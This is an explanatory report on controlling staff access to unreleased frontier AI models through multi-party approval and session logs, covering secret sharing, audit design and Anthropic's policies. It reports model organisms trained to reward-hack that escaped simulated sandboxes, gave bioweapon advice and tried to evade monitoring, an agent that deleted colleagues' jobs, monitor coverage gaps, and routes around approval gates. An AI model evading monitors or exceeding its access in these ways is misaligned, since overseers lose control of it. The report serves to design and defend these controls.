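# Multi-Party Authorization for Access to Unreleased Frontier AI Models

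## Access to unreleased AI models inside a laboratory

The companies that build the most capable AI models are the first to use them. Staff at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, work with new models for weeks or months before customers can, and some of those models never go on sale. An unreleased model is one that its developer uses internally but has not released to the public, whether or not it plans to. Such models are often more capable than anything on the market, have fewer safeguards, or both.

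A company can control the use of its unreleased models with multi-party authorization and session logs. Multi-party authorization is a rule, enforced by software, that a sensitive action needs approval from at least one person other than the requester. A session log records who used a model, when, with what permissions, and what they sent and received.

Suppose a researcher at one of these companies opens a session with its strongest internal model at eleven at night. No colleague has agreed to the session or knows about it, and no server saves what the researcher types or what the model returns. The researcher probably just wants to finish an experiment before morning. Whether the company's systems should allow the session depends largely on which model it is and what the session lets the researcher do with it.

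### Who uses these models, and for what

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively inside the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same definition but adds that the system must already be doing useful work, which excludes tools still under construction. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that does sensitive work inside a laboratory, including models that outsiders can also use. This broader definition has some merit, because a public model with its filters switched off raises many of the same concerns as a model that nobody outside the laboratory has seen.

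The period of internal-only use varies. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for roughly six months before its launch, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, from 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April and gave access only to a small set of cybersecurity partners.

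Who has access is harder to establish, because companies publish so little about it. Stix and colleagues therefore outline three hypothetical cases: access for the whole company, perhaps including contractors; for selected teams; or for a few people, such as executives. Charnock and colleagues say developers should disclose the approximate number and seniority of staff with access. Some users are themselves AI systems, since one system can call on another.

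More is known about what these models are used for. Charnock and colleagues list AI research, machine-learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating other models, safety research, and maintaining the systems that train and run models. They also report that Anthropic's staff estimate Mythos Preview makes them four times as productive on average. With gains of that size, these models are everyday tools, so any access rule will apply to thousands of routine daytime sessions as well as the occasional one at night.

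### The kinds of internal model

Many internal models are early versions of coming products. They change often, and there is little evidence about them. Anthropic now reviews a model before deploying it internally, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) that this review is much shorter than the one before release and relies mostly on tests of even earlier versions. So the first employees to use a new model are partly finding out what it can do.

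Other models are not meant for public release. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on protecting internal models, uses the term "infrastructure models" for those a company builds for its own workflows, such as AI research or monitoring other models for signs of trouble. The essay also lists permissive variants, which developers tune for sensitive fields such as cybersecurity and may share with vetted outsiders, and versions that developers train on dangerous material to learn how much harm a model could do if misused.

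A helpful-only model is a version trained to comply with any request, including harmful ones. Laboratories need such versions to measure what a model can do, because if a model refuses to discuss a virus, the tester can't learn whether it could have helped. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial of how much the model improved people's work on virology protocols. The trial compared people using this version with people who had an older model or no model.

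A helpful-only model differs from an ordinary model running without filters because it lacks training to refuse requests. A public model usually has two safeguards. It is trained to refuse certain requests, and separate programs called classifiers check its inputs and outputs and block prohibited material. A company can switch off the classifiers and leave the refusals intact. Anthropic drew this distinction when it disclosed security incidents involving three of its models, one of them an "internal research test model". The models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training, so they were not helpful-only. A helpful-only model has neither safeguard unless the company adds classifiers to it.

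Researchers also deliberately train some models to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. They call these "model organisms", by analogy with laboratory mice. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model of the Opus class, the larger of Anthropic's widely sold models, that was trained on 80 practice environments in which it could earn its reward by cheating. When given simulated tasks, the model tended to break out of its simulated enclosure and attack simulated computer systems. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring in order to cheat. Another model simulated every tool it used, so it did no real damage, but its weights still exist. Some of the riskiest models in a laboratory therefore belong to its safety researchers, which makes it awkward to treat the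 danger of a model and the trustworthiness of its user as the same problem.

### Model 2

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 provides the clearest public example of an internal-only model that outperforms its developer's released models. It describes an unnamed system, "Model 2", as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, then the company's top model. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that staff used both models heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work (tasks that a model carries out by itself over many steps). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of these.

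Estimates of Model 2's lead vary by test. Mowshowitz reports that it led by only 1.5 points on Anthropic's general capability index, which he equates to about a month of progress. On a test built from problems that Anthropic staff had once had to diagnose, it solved 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimates that a model able to fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mowshowitz guesses that the company built Model 2 for internal research and did not bother with the general skills that the index measures. If he is right, an outsider comparing general scores would underestimate how good the model is at the work employees use it for.

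Anthropic began with a limited deployment of Model 2 in parts of the company that had better controls. Internal access can therefore have several levels, even within one laboratory.

### How internal access differs from public access

Members of the public have limited access to a model. Kwon and Casper describe external access as tiered, metered and logged, meaning that customers get a defined set of functions and the company counts and records their usage. Anthropic's generally released models also run behind real-time classifiers. Anthropic studies misuse after the fact too, and its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) assigns labels to groups that the company has observed abusing its models. This work probably requires records of what customers send.

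Employees often face weaker safeguards than customers do. Kwon and Casper give the company's reasons, which are that it controls the environment, it knows who the users are, and weaker safeguards make the models more useful for research. These reasons are decent, since an employee has a name, a contract and a manager, while a customer may have only an email address. It is still a little odd that the anonymous customer may leave a more complete record than the identified employee with the stronger model. Stix and colleagues add that companies have weaker commercial incentives to invest in safeguards for internal use, since customers don't see the failures.

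The boundary can also fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an eleven-month lapse. The contractors' traffic was labeled for internal use, and that label alone turned off the filters.

### Four kinds of access

"Access to a model" can mean at least four things, and they differ in what a person can do with them.

Conversing with a model means sending it text and reading the reply. The person gains information, which may be harmless or may be a working method for breaking into a hospital's network. Conversation can also slowly leak the model itself, because someone who collects enough of its answers can train another model on them, a practice called distillation. thezvi describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Mythos Preview and could then converse with it without restriction. He thought distillation was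 a more likely danger in that case than biological weapons.

A model run as an agent with tools can execute code, edit files and start other programs. Inside a laboratory, the tools can be powerful. Kwon and Casper mention read access to private code, write access to experimental code and the ability to launch training runs. A person using such an agent no longer needs much effort, or even intent, to cause harm. One Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and the agent deleted a number of other jobs, apparently by accident.

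Interactive access includes both conversation and agent use. A person with this access can give the model prompts or tasks and receive its output, but cannot take a copy of the model. The researcher at eleven at night has interactive access.

Changing a model's training or safeguards affects people other than the one who makes the change. The simplest change is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message. Stix and colleagues point out that an employee who could edit it freely might tell the model always to act in that employee's interest. They cite a milder episode at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, where Grok 3 was for a time instructed to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An employee with more access might switch off a classifier, or train the model further into a variant that colleagues then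 reuse without checking it.

Copying the weights is the most drastic kind of access. Weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, and whoever has them can run the model on other machines without the developer's safeguards. Delaney and colleagues note that a thief could also train away any remaining refusals. A company can end other kinds of access by closing an account, but it cannot recall a copy. Anthropic has therefore reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access (permission that is always in force) to systems that hold weights.

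These kinds of access overlap and have no clear order of severity. An agent with broad permissions might reach the weights, and a long conversation with a helpful-only model could do more damage than a small edit to a system prompt. But a control that stops someone from copying weights may do nothing to limit what that person asks the model.

### Alone or with approval, logged or unlogged

For each of these kinds of access, a company decides whether one person can proceed alone or needs someone else's approval, and whether to keep a record.

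| | Logged | Unlogged |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | The researcher starts at will. The company can reconstruct the session later. | The researcher starts at will. Afterwards the company has only the researcher's memory to go on. |
| With approval | A colleague agrees beforehand. The company can compare the stated purpose with what happened. | A colleague agrees beforehand, then has to take the researcher's word for what followed. |

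The session at eleven at night belongs in the top right-hand cell. Approval and logging are independent choices, so this cell and the bottom left one are not opposite ends of a single scale from loose to strict. Approval determines beforehand whether a session may begin, while a log records what happens during it. A server can store every word of a session that nobody approved, and an approval system can grant access to a model whose traffic is never stored.

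Logs can help a company assess access that nobody approved. The contractors who got hold of a key to Mythos Preview used the model without approval, but Anthropic could read the logs, and it judged the risk from the episode to be low. If a manager instead approved a week's work with a helpful-only model for a virology study, and the company kept no transcripts, the manager would know that the study existed and who was running it, but nothing about the several hundred questions the researcher went on to ask.

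A person or an automated system still has to read a log for it to reveal anything. Anthropic's offline monitoring, the automated review of activity after the event, excludes some internal use other than coding, though Anthropic logs most of that use. An unread log will not stop anyone during a session, but an investigator can use it to review the session months later.

A company can also choose different cells for different kinds of access. It could require a second person's approval before anyone copies weights, only log staff conversations with a model that is about to go on sale, and require both approval and logging when someone wants to run a helpful-only model as an agent.

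## How multi-party authorization and session logging work

Banks, armed forces and operators of large computer systems used versions of both multi-party authorization and session logging long before there were unreleased AI models to protect.

### From two keys to two people

Saltzer and Schroeder introduced separation of privilege to computer security in 1975, as one of eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They argued that a lock that needs two keys is more robust and flexible than a lock that needs one, an observation they credited to the British computer scientist Roger Needham. The owner can store the keys apart and give them to different people, so a single accident, lie or disloyal employee is not enough to open the lock. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way, as do nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both give the correct command.

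The principle also applies when one researcher holds both keys, such as a password and a hardware key, but that researcher can still act alone. Multi-party authorization is the special case in which different people must hold the keys. The glossary in Saltzer and Schroeder defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which makes room for human judgment and so discourages abuse. A form on which researchers must explain why they need a model is a prescript, and it may deter some misuse even when nobody reads the answers closely.

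In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson applied separation of duty, a long-standing bookkeeping practice, to computer security. Armed forces mostly worry about secrets getting out, but businesses, they argued, worry more about employees falsifying records. Under separation of duty, a firm divides a transaction into steps and gives them to different people. If one clerk orders goods, another records their arrival and a third approves payment, none of them can, without a colleague's help, pay a friend for goods that never came.

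Nash and Poland replied by describing a commercial product, already widely used for financial transactions, that enforced a sensible separation of duty but still failed both Clark and Wilson's rules and the US government's criteria for secure computers. They also gave a real example of a dynamic policy, in which a person's permissions depend on what has already happened to the item. Unlike a static policy, which permanently divides employees into requesters and approvers, a dynamic policy lets anyone qualified do either job, but never both for the same item. Research laboratories probably need a dynamic policy, because the person best placed to judge a request for a helpful-only model is often another researcher who makes such requests.

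*Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, gives several reasons for requiring a second person's approval. The second person may catch a mistake. Employees with bad intentions risk discipline, and outside attackers risk detection. An attacker also has to compromise a second person or prepare a request good enough to pass review. Approvals also help investigators afterwards if the company keeps them in a permanent record that nobody can alter.

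Mistakes, the first item on that list, were a large part of Google's case. Under its Zero Touch Prod project, Google requires every change to its live systems to be made by automation, checked beforehand by software, or made by an engineer through an audited emergency path. Google estimates that the project could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages it evaluated. That estimate covers the whole project, so the share due to approvals alone is presumably smaller.

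Approval beforehand is weaker than the two-person rule, under which two authorised people stay together for the whole task. Some companies come close to the stricter rule. At the British bank Monzo (2023), two engineers can temporarily raise their privileges together when they have to make an unplanned change. More commonly, the approver clicks a button and goes back to other work while the requester carries on alone.

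### One request, step by step

Suppose that this time the researcher working at eleven at night asks for permission to use a helpful-only model for four hours. The procedure below combines features that several companies have described separately.

The researcher logs in with a hardware key, a small device that holds a secret number and uses it to sign a challenge from the server. The secret never leaves the device, and the signature works only for the real site, so an attacker can't reuse anything collected by a fake login page. The key helps much less if an attacker already controls the researcher's laptop.

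The researcher then writes a justification that names the model and version, the safeguards that will be off, the tools the model can use, the session's length and the experiment it serves. Barrett and colleagues recommend tying the reason to something a program can check, such as a ticket or case number. When support staff open a customer's payment details, for instance, software can check that the details belong to the customer whose case they cited. If a laboratory made researchers cite an entry in a register of experiments, instead of letting them just type "testing", its software could reject a request for a helpful-only model when the cited experiment is on the ordinary one.

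Software then sends the request to someone eligible to approve it. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes an internal service, AccessManager, that sends requests to the approvers listed in a policy. Google gives a sample policy in which an administrator can run a command once a lead administrator approves it. Monzo's *Humans who can RPC* (2022) describes a more equal arrangement, in which engineers who contribute to a piece of software approve each other's use of its sensitive functions.

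The approver reads the request and may refuse it. Barrett and colleagues point out that refusing can be hard if the request comes from a manager, a senior engineer or someone standing at the approver's desk. They write that the system is of little value if people cannot say no in practice. They suggest letting approvers refer a case to a security team afterwards, or having independent auditors review some or all approvals.

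If the approver agrees, the system issues a grant, a record that this account may use this model with these settings until three in the morning. Google (2024) protects its live services with a version it calls "access on demand". Staff who are eligible for a powerful role can hold it only for a limited time, typically less than a day, after giving a reason and getting approval. OpenAI also sets grants for sensitive resources to expire, and Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommends the same combination of coworker approval, time limit and business reason.

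A grant of access matters only if a system blocks people who don't have one. At Google, engineers send commands to a program called the Tool Proxy instead of directly to the server they want to change. The proxy logs the request, checks that the engineer belongs to the right group, waits for approval, runs the command and returns the result. The servers reject direct connections except in emergencies, so engineers can't normally bypass the proxy.

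For an AI model, the equivalent place to enforce the rule is the serving system, the machines that hold the model in memory and answer prompts. These machines should accept traffic only through the gateway that checks grants. The gateway should check grants at every prompt so that a security team can end a session in progress.

The grant expires at three o'clock and the next prompt fails, so nobody has to remember to close the session. If the researcher has started an agent on a long task, the agent's permission also has to end at three. Otherwise, a four-hour approval could let the agent run all week.

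Days later, an auditor compares the session with the request. At Google, a security team audits every grant of access to the most critical services, which is feasible because such grants are rare. The audits also help make these grants rarer, because if auditors see engineers repeatedly requesting a powerful role for the same job, the company can build a narrower tool for it.

Most everyday requests need much less than this. Google's proxies can run harmless commands, such as listing how much computing power a job uses, without approval. OpenAI's job advertisement for an *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform* sets a similar aim, that routine access should be automatic and sensitive access should be time-limited and accountable. If a laboratory required approval for every conversation with every internal model, its approvers would probably soon stop reading the requests.

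### Several approvers and split keys

A laboratory can use an m-of-n rule, which requires approval from at least m people in a group of n. Under a three-of-five rule, any three members can authorise a session, and any three can block it by refusing, because only two others could approve it. Requiring all five to approve would give every member a veto, and a single absence could stop the work.

If such a rule exists only in software, an administrator may be able to get around it by editing the policy or inserting a false approval into the database. Cryptography can make this harder. The laboratory encrypts the model's weights so that a machine needs a secret key to load them, then splits the key so that no administrator holds all of it.

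In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) showed how to split a secret into n pieces so that any k of them recover it, while k − 1 reveal nothing about it. His k is the m in an m-of-n rule. He started from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary locks, one to keep out each possible group of five, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

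Shamir's scheme uses a curve instead of locks, and for k = 2 the curve is a straight line. The owner of the secret picks a line with a random slope that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the secret, then gives each person one point on the line. Any two people can reconstruct the line from their points and read off the secret. One person can't do this alone, because many different lines pass through any one point.

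A small case shows why one piece is useless. Let the secret be 7, and do all arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. With a slope of 5, the line is q(x) = 7 + 5x, and three people receive these pieces:

- q(1) = 12, which leaves 1
- q(2) = 17, which leaves 6
- q(3) = 22, which leaves 0

The holders of q(1) and q(2) subtract to find the slope, 6 − 1 = 5. They then subtract the slope from q(1) to get the secret, q(0) = 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Someone who holds only q(1) learns nothing about the secret, because each possible secret from 0 to 10 matches that piece with exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely. For larger k, the owner uses a random polynomial of degree k − 1, which takes k points to determine. Real keys need a prime far larger than 11.

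Shamir imagined a company that requires three executives to sign every cheque. Each executive carries a card with one piece of the signing key. A machine accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key, so a dishonest executive needs at least two accomplices. If there are five cards, the company can still sign after losing two, and a thief who steals only two cannot sign. The company can also issue new pieces of the same key from time to time, so that a thief cannot slowly collect three that work together. The scheme doesn't prevent the company from choosing a bad rule, such as giving the president three pieces, which would let the president sign alone.

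When the key is rebuilt, one machine holds all of it, and whoever controls that machine can copy it. Threshold cryptography can avoid this by letting several parties jointly sign or decrypt while the key stays divided among them (NIST, 2025). NIST, the US standards institute, is still collecting designs. It published its final call for submissions in January (NIST, 2026) and scheduled a third round of preview talks for September and October.

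Split keys are better suited to protecting stored model weights than to controlling conversations with a running model. Once a machine has decrypted and loaded the model, anyone the serving system lets through can use it without a key for each prompt. A laboratory could extend the method to interactive access by requiring every grant to carry a signature made jointly by two people who each hold part of a key. An administrator who inserted a false approval into the database could not produce that signature, but might be able to change the serving system so that it stopped checking signatures.

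### What a useful session log contains

According to Barrett and colleagues, the most useful logs record specific actions, such as pushing a particular configuration file. An entry showing only that an engineer opened an interactive session, where they could type any command, reveals very little. Recording the commands only partly solves this, because a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many command recorders, and a person may need to replay even a full transcript on a screen to follow it.

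Sessions with an AI model are just as open-ended, but they are easier to record. Prompts and replies are mostly text and pass through servers that the laboratory controls, so the laboratory can save them without relying on the researcher's laptop. A useful record includes the account, the approver, the stated reason, every prompt and reply and, for agents, every tool call and its result. It also includes the exact model version, the system prompt and any disabled safeguards, since an investigator may want to rerun a suspicious exchange. Requests that approvers refused belong in the record too, because an investigator will want to know if the researcher asked several other people before finding one who agreed.

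To protect privacy or save storage, a company could log only the times of sessions and the amount of text. Such a log might well reveal large-scale distillation, but it would not reveal one short conversation about a pathogen. Full transcripts create a different risk, because a log of a helpful-only model's answers on virology is a collection of hazardous text. The company therefore has to limit who can read the transcripts, and should log who does.

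The people whose actions are in a log must not be able to edit it. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of relying on detection in place of prevention, because a clever attacker can undo records of tampering stored on the same computer. Append-only storage partly solves this problem by letting the serving system add entries that nobody can change or delete for a set period. A laboratory can also chain the entries together by including in each one a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the previous entry. If someone alters an entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next entry, so the forger has to recompute every hash that follows. An outsider who holds a copy of the latest hash can still detect the forgery, because the recomputed hash won't match that copy.

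Separate custody means a different team controls the log storage, through accounts that neither the researcher nor the administrators of the serving system can use. But an administrator who cannot touch old entries could still switch off recording, run a session and switch it on again, leaving the old entries intact but no record of that session. To prevent this, the serving system can withhold each reply until the log store confirms it has saved the exchange. A team outside the serving group should also control that setting.

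The company also has to decide who reads the log. Barrett and colleagues write that teams at Google usually review their own members' emergency access, because close colleagues can spot well-disguised misuse, such as repeatedly accessing a resource the person probably does not need. A central group looks for outside attackers who move from team to team, and may set tripwires that few people know about.

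Laboratories now use AI models for part of this work. OpenAI monitors training, testing and some other uses of its strongest models, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces concerning activity. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says offline monitoring can be more accurate than real-time filtering because it can use more computing power and take longer.

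### Emergency access

Approval systems sometimes fail, and a faulty update can lock out everyone, including the people who could repair the system. For such cases, Barrett and colleagues describe emergency access that bypasses the authorization system completely. They would generally restrict it to the team responsible for keeping the service running and monitor every use. For some networks, they would also allow it only from rooms with extra physical security. The team should test the mechanism regularly to make sure it will work in an emergency.

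An emergency path can skip the normal procedure and still require a second person. Google requires another employee's approval even for emergency access to its most critical services. The one exception is for lockouts, when the system for requesting approval may not be working. Google keeps the login keys for lockouts offline on tamper-resistant hardware and records the whole session whenever someone uses them. Monzo's strictest setting blocks most engineers from using a sensitive function entirely, but on-call security engineers can use the function during an incident with a second person's approval.

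Few research needs are emergencies in this sense, and a deadline is not one. But any employee who notices a model causing damage, such as an agent deleting colleagues' jobs, should be able to stop it without asking anyone, since a wrong decision to stop usually does less harm than a wrong decision to start. Barrett and colleagues warn that, without a culture that takes auditing seriously, emergency access can become routine and audits can become a formality. Researchers who find the ordinary route slow would have an obvious reason to use emergency access routinely.

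### A worked example

How much an approver helps depends on how often they approve bad requests. The inputs in this example are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, not estimates for a real laboratory.

Suppose 100 people have accounts that can access a sensitive model. Each account independently has a 2% chance per year of going bad, because its owner is malicious or an outsider has taken it over. The chance that all 100 accounts stay good is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one bad account is about 87%. If one person can act alone, and every bad account leads to misuse, the chance of misuse that year is also about 87%.

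Adding an approver lowers this risk. If each bad account makes one bad request and approvers wrongly pass 10% of such requests, each account has a 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2% chance of producing a successful misuse. The chance of at least one success in the year is then 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. If approvers pass half of the bad requests, it rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

These figures assume that a refusal is final. If the requester can instead ask five approvers in turn, and each independently passes 10% of bad requests, a bad request succeeds about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). The yearly chance of a successful misuse then rises from 18% to about 56%, nearly as high as with a single approver who passes half of all bad requests.

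| Rule (all inputs assumed) | Share of bad requests that succeed | Chance of at least one success in a year |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 100% | 87% |
| One approver, who passes 50% | 50% | 63% |
| Any one of five approvers, asked in turn, each passing 10% | 41% | 56% |
| One approver, who passes 10% | 10% | 18% |
| Two approvers who must both agree, each passing 10% | 1% | 2% |

A laboratory can prevent this kind of shopping around by having software assign the approver and by keeping any refusal attached to the request, so that anyone who later sees the request also sees the refusal. The 2% in the bottom row is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the two approvers judge independently. If one simply agrees with the other, the figure returns to 18%.

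The number of people who can approve requests also matters. Under the same assumptions, there is about a 60% chance that two or more of the 100 accounts are compromised in the same year. If one attacker controls both, and anyone can approve a colleague's request, the attacker can use one account to approve the other's request. If only five people can approve requests, the chance that at least one of their accounts is compromised in a given year is about 10%.

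Real cases are also less independent than these. Barrett and colleagues note that requesters and approvers in a large organisation usually work on the same kind of centrally managed computer, so an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into many. Google therefore has requesters confirm very risky operations on a separate, hardened phone. This protects against widespread compromise of office computers, but not against a malicious employee, who can confirm their own request. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with a second person's approval.

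### What the design cannot stop

Two people who both want to misuse a model can satisfy a two-person approval rule. Requiring more approvers makes collusion harder, and the session log still helps investigators as long as its custodians are not involved. Neither measure prevents misuse if enough people collude.

An honest approver can also believe a false reason. A virologist who plans to misuse a helpful-only model could submit the same request as one who plans to test it, citing the same real experiment. Software can confirm that the experiment exists and that the researcher works on it, but it cannot determine how the researcher intends to use the model's answers.

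Even an honest request leaves the requester free to do many different things once the session begins. Barrett and colleagues observe that an approver can be much more confident about what they are authorising when the request is for one narrow function. A chat window allows a very wide range of uses, so an approver can be less sure what they are authorising.

A laboratory can limit what some sessions can do, for example by building a tool that runs a fixed set of test questions and returns only the scores. Open-ended research does not fit into such tools. Google has the same problem with engineers who cannot predict which commands they will need, and often has a second person approve each command before it runs. For a conversation with a model, a colleague would have to read several hundred prompts as the researcher writes them, which amounts to the two-person rule.

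The gate also doesn't prevent access through routes that bypass it. A researcher might find a forgotten test server that runs the same model, borrow another team's login credentials, or use a copy of the weights on machines that the gateway does not cover. Someone who can change the serving system's code could remove the check. To reduce this risk, Google blocks software from running on its live machines unless a colleague has reviewed it. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* explains that this limits what one employee can do alone, whether that person is malicious, has lost control of an account or received access by mistake.

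But Google acknowledges that the system can slow the early stages of development and that some workloads must always run without it. Much of the work in an AI laboratory involves early-stage experimental code that changes quickly, so changed code may be one of the hardest routes to close.

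## What laboratories and laws require today

Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules that require employees to get someone else's approval for access to model weights. None of the five leading American developers has published a general rule requiring such approval for employees who only want to converse with an unreleased model. The main laws on frontier AI, in California, New York and the European Union, do not require such a rule either.

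### Approval for weights at Anthropic

Anthropic's first and broadest proposal, from July 2023, called for two-party control over all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models. Nobody would have permanent access to an environment critical to production. The company argued that even young laboratories could manage this, and suggested that governments make it a condition of their contracts with AI developers and cloud providers. Systems that "host" a model presumably include the machines that answer prompts. But the proposal is about people who access those machines, for instance to repair or change them, and it leaves open whether someone who only sends prompts would need a coworker's agreement.

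By October 2024 the plan had become narrower. Anthropic (2026) still keeps a non-binding outline from that month on its policy page. Under the outline, multi-party authorization would end permanent, high-privilege access to weights, and researchers would get good tools that work without direct access to them. This is sensible because fewer people would need to request the weights, and approvers could concentrate on the few requests that remain. But more research would then happen through interactive access, for which the outline does not require a second person's approval.

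Anthropic had multi-party authorization in place by May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its name for a stronger set of protections. An employee needs a physical security key, a written justification and a second person's approval for each limited period of access to model weights. This protects against a stolen account, and Anthropic noted that it also gives security staff less activity to watch. The company said the work was unfinished and that it still had to reduce, among other things, exceptions to its controls and ways around them.

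Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, extends the two-party approval requirement to weights "and other sensitive resources". The company withheld some details for public safety, so outsiders cannot tell whether those resources include a helpful-only model. Anthropic's August report still listed two-party approval for weights among ten controls, according to a security blogger's reading of that report, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which.

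### Monitoring of conversations and agents at Anthropic

For interactive access, Anthropic has mostly relied on monitoring what people and models do. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) traces this approach to October 2024. The company decided then to require access controls and monitoring for models used internally, instead of the intensive red-teaming (attempts by testers to defeat the safeguards) it required for public products. The standard for sharing a less restricted model with trusted users also mentioned log retention, but only as something a sufficient set of measures "could include".

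By February 2026, a Claude model was checking at least 10% of the code edits and commands made by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for more than 90% of the company's employees. It flagged about 10,000 items a week. A second model removed common false alarms, and a researcher then read machine-written summaries and about 20 transcripts. A small minority of staff had opted out, some because they worked with private user data. In one test, the monitor caught 91% of 187 invented attack scenarios.

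That monitor checks for misbehaviour by the model, such as sabotage of the company's code. Anthropic has separate monitors for misuse by employees, such as requests for help with a pathogen, and these cover much but not all of its internal traffic.

The August figures are more detailed and show how little ordinary conversation the monitor reviews. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's main monitor reviewed 25% of consequential tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and, inconsistently, 0.02% of everything else. A chat without tools seems to belong in the last group. If the monitor samples each exchange independently at that rate, there is about a 6% chance that it reviews at least one of a researcher's 300 exchanges with a model (1 − 0.9998³⁰⁰). The company stores much more than it reviews.

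On 31 August, after a series of incidents in which models reached real computer systems during tests, Anthropic said it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Both changes concern agents, and the second concerns accidents, so they largely don't cover a researcher who deliberately misuses a model through a chat window.

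The company's next step is a goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, last updated on 19 October 2026. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic wants comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development activities. AI systems would search these records for security threats and worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. The company has not defined "critical", and it is unclear whether a late-night conversation about virology would count as AI development. The company publicly grades itself against its roadmap goals, but explicitly declines to call them hard commitments.

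The October update also mentions that Anthropic now cryptographically signs all its internal token traffic (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The company did this while building a system to check that outputs come from a particular set of weights. Signatures could make a session log harder to falsify, but a company can sign text without keeping a record of it.

Over three years, Anthropic has introduced approval requirements for access to its weights and some resources it does not name, while its plans for everything else now rely on records.

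### Basic and sophisticated insiders

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains the security standard behind the May 2025 control. It required the company to be "highly protected" against most attackers who might try to steal weights. The listed attackers included internal employees, but a footnote excluded many of these employees.

The footnote divides insiders by their access to systems that process model weights. Basic insiders have neither permanent nor temporary access, while sophisticated insiders have permanent access or can request temporary access. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders but put sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with any insider whom a state has recruited or coerced. The names are misleading because the categories don't depend on skill. Even a mediocre engineer counts as a sophisticated insider if they can request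 access.

Two-party control applies only to people who can request access to weights, and anyone who can do that is by definition a sophisticated insider. The control therefore acts mainly on people Anthropic did not claim to be protected against. It may still stop some of them, and it helps when an outsider has taken over an employee's account, but the standard did not require it to stop a determined employee.

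Earlier versions had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The wider exclusion took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic activated the standard. Anthropic explains the change by the harms it expected from models of that generation. For chemical and biological weapons, it worried about large numbers of people getting hold of an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats safeguards, than through theft. It also thought the few employees capable of stealing weights would not change the risk much. For automated AI research, it worried that AI systems would commit sabotage inside the company, which generally requires no theft.

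This argument is reasonable for theft but much weaker for insiders, because an employee who has a helpful-only model at work doesn't need to steal the weights or jailbreak the model. It also depends on harm requiring many users. That was more plausible for the models of May 2025 than for one like Mythos Preview, which a single skilled person might use to do serious damage.

### The dispute over cloud providers

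Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued in late 2025 that Anthropic was probably not meeting this standard. Anthropic's models run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the standard listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers that Anthropic had to withstand. Habryka argued that such a team at a cloud provider, with support from its own executives, could get nearly unlimited physical access to machines holding Claude's weights, and that a moderately skilled group with that access could probably extract them. He thought an attempt was unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider one worth the risk within a year at about 6%. But he objected that Anthropic had promised protection against this class of attacker whether or not they were motivated to attack.

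Jason Clinton, who works on security at Anthropic, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, replied instead that the May 2025 exclusion already put Habryka's scenario out of scope. On this reading, people at a partner company who have authorised access count as insiders.

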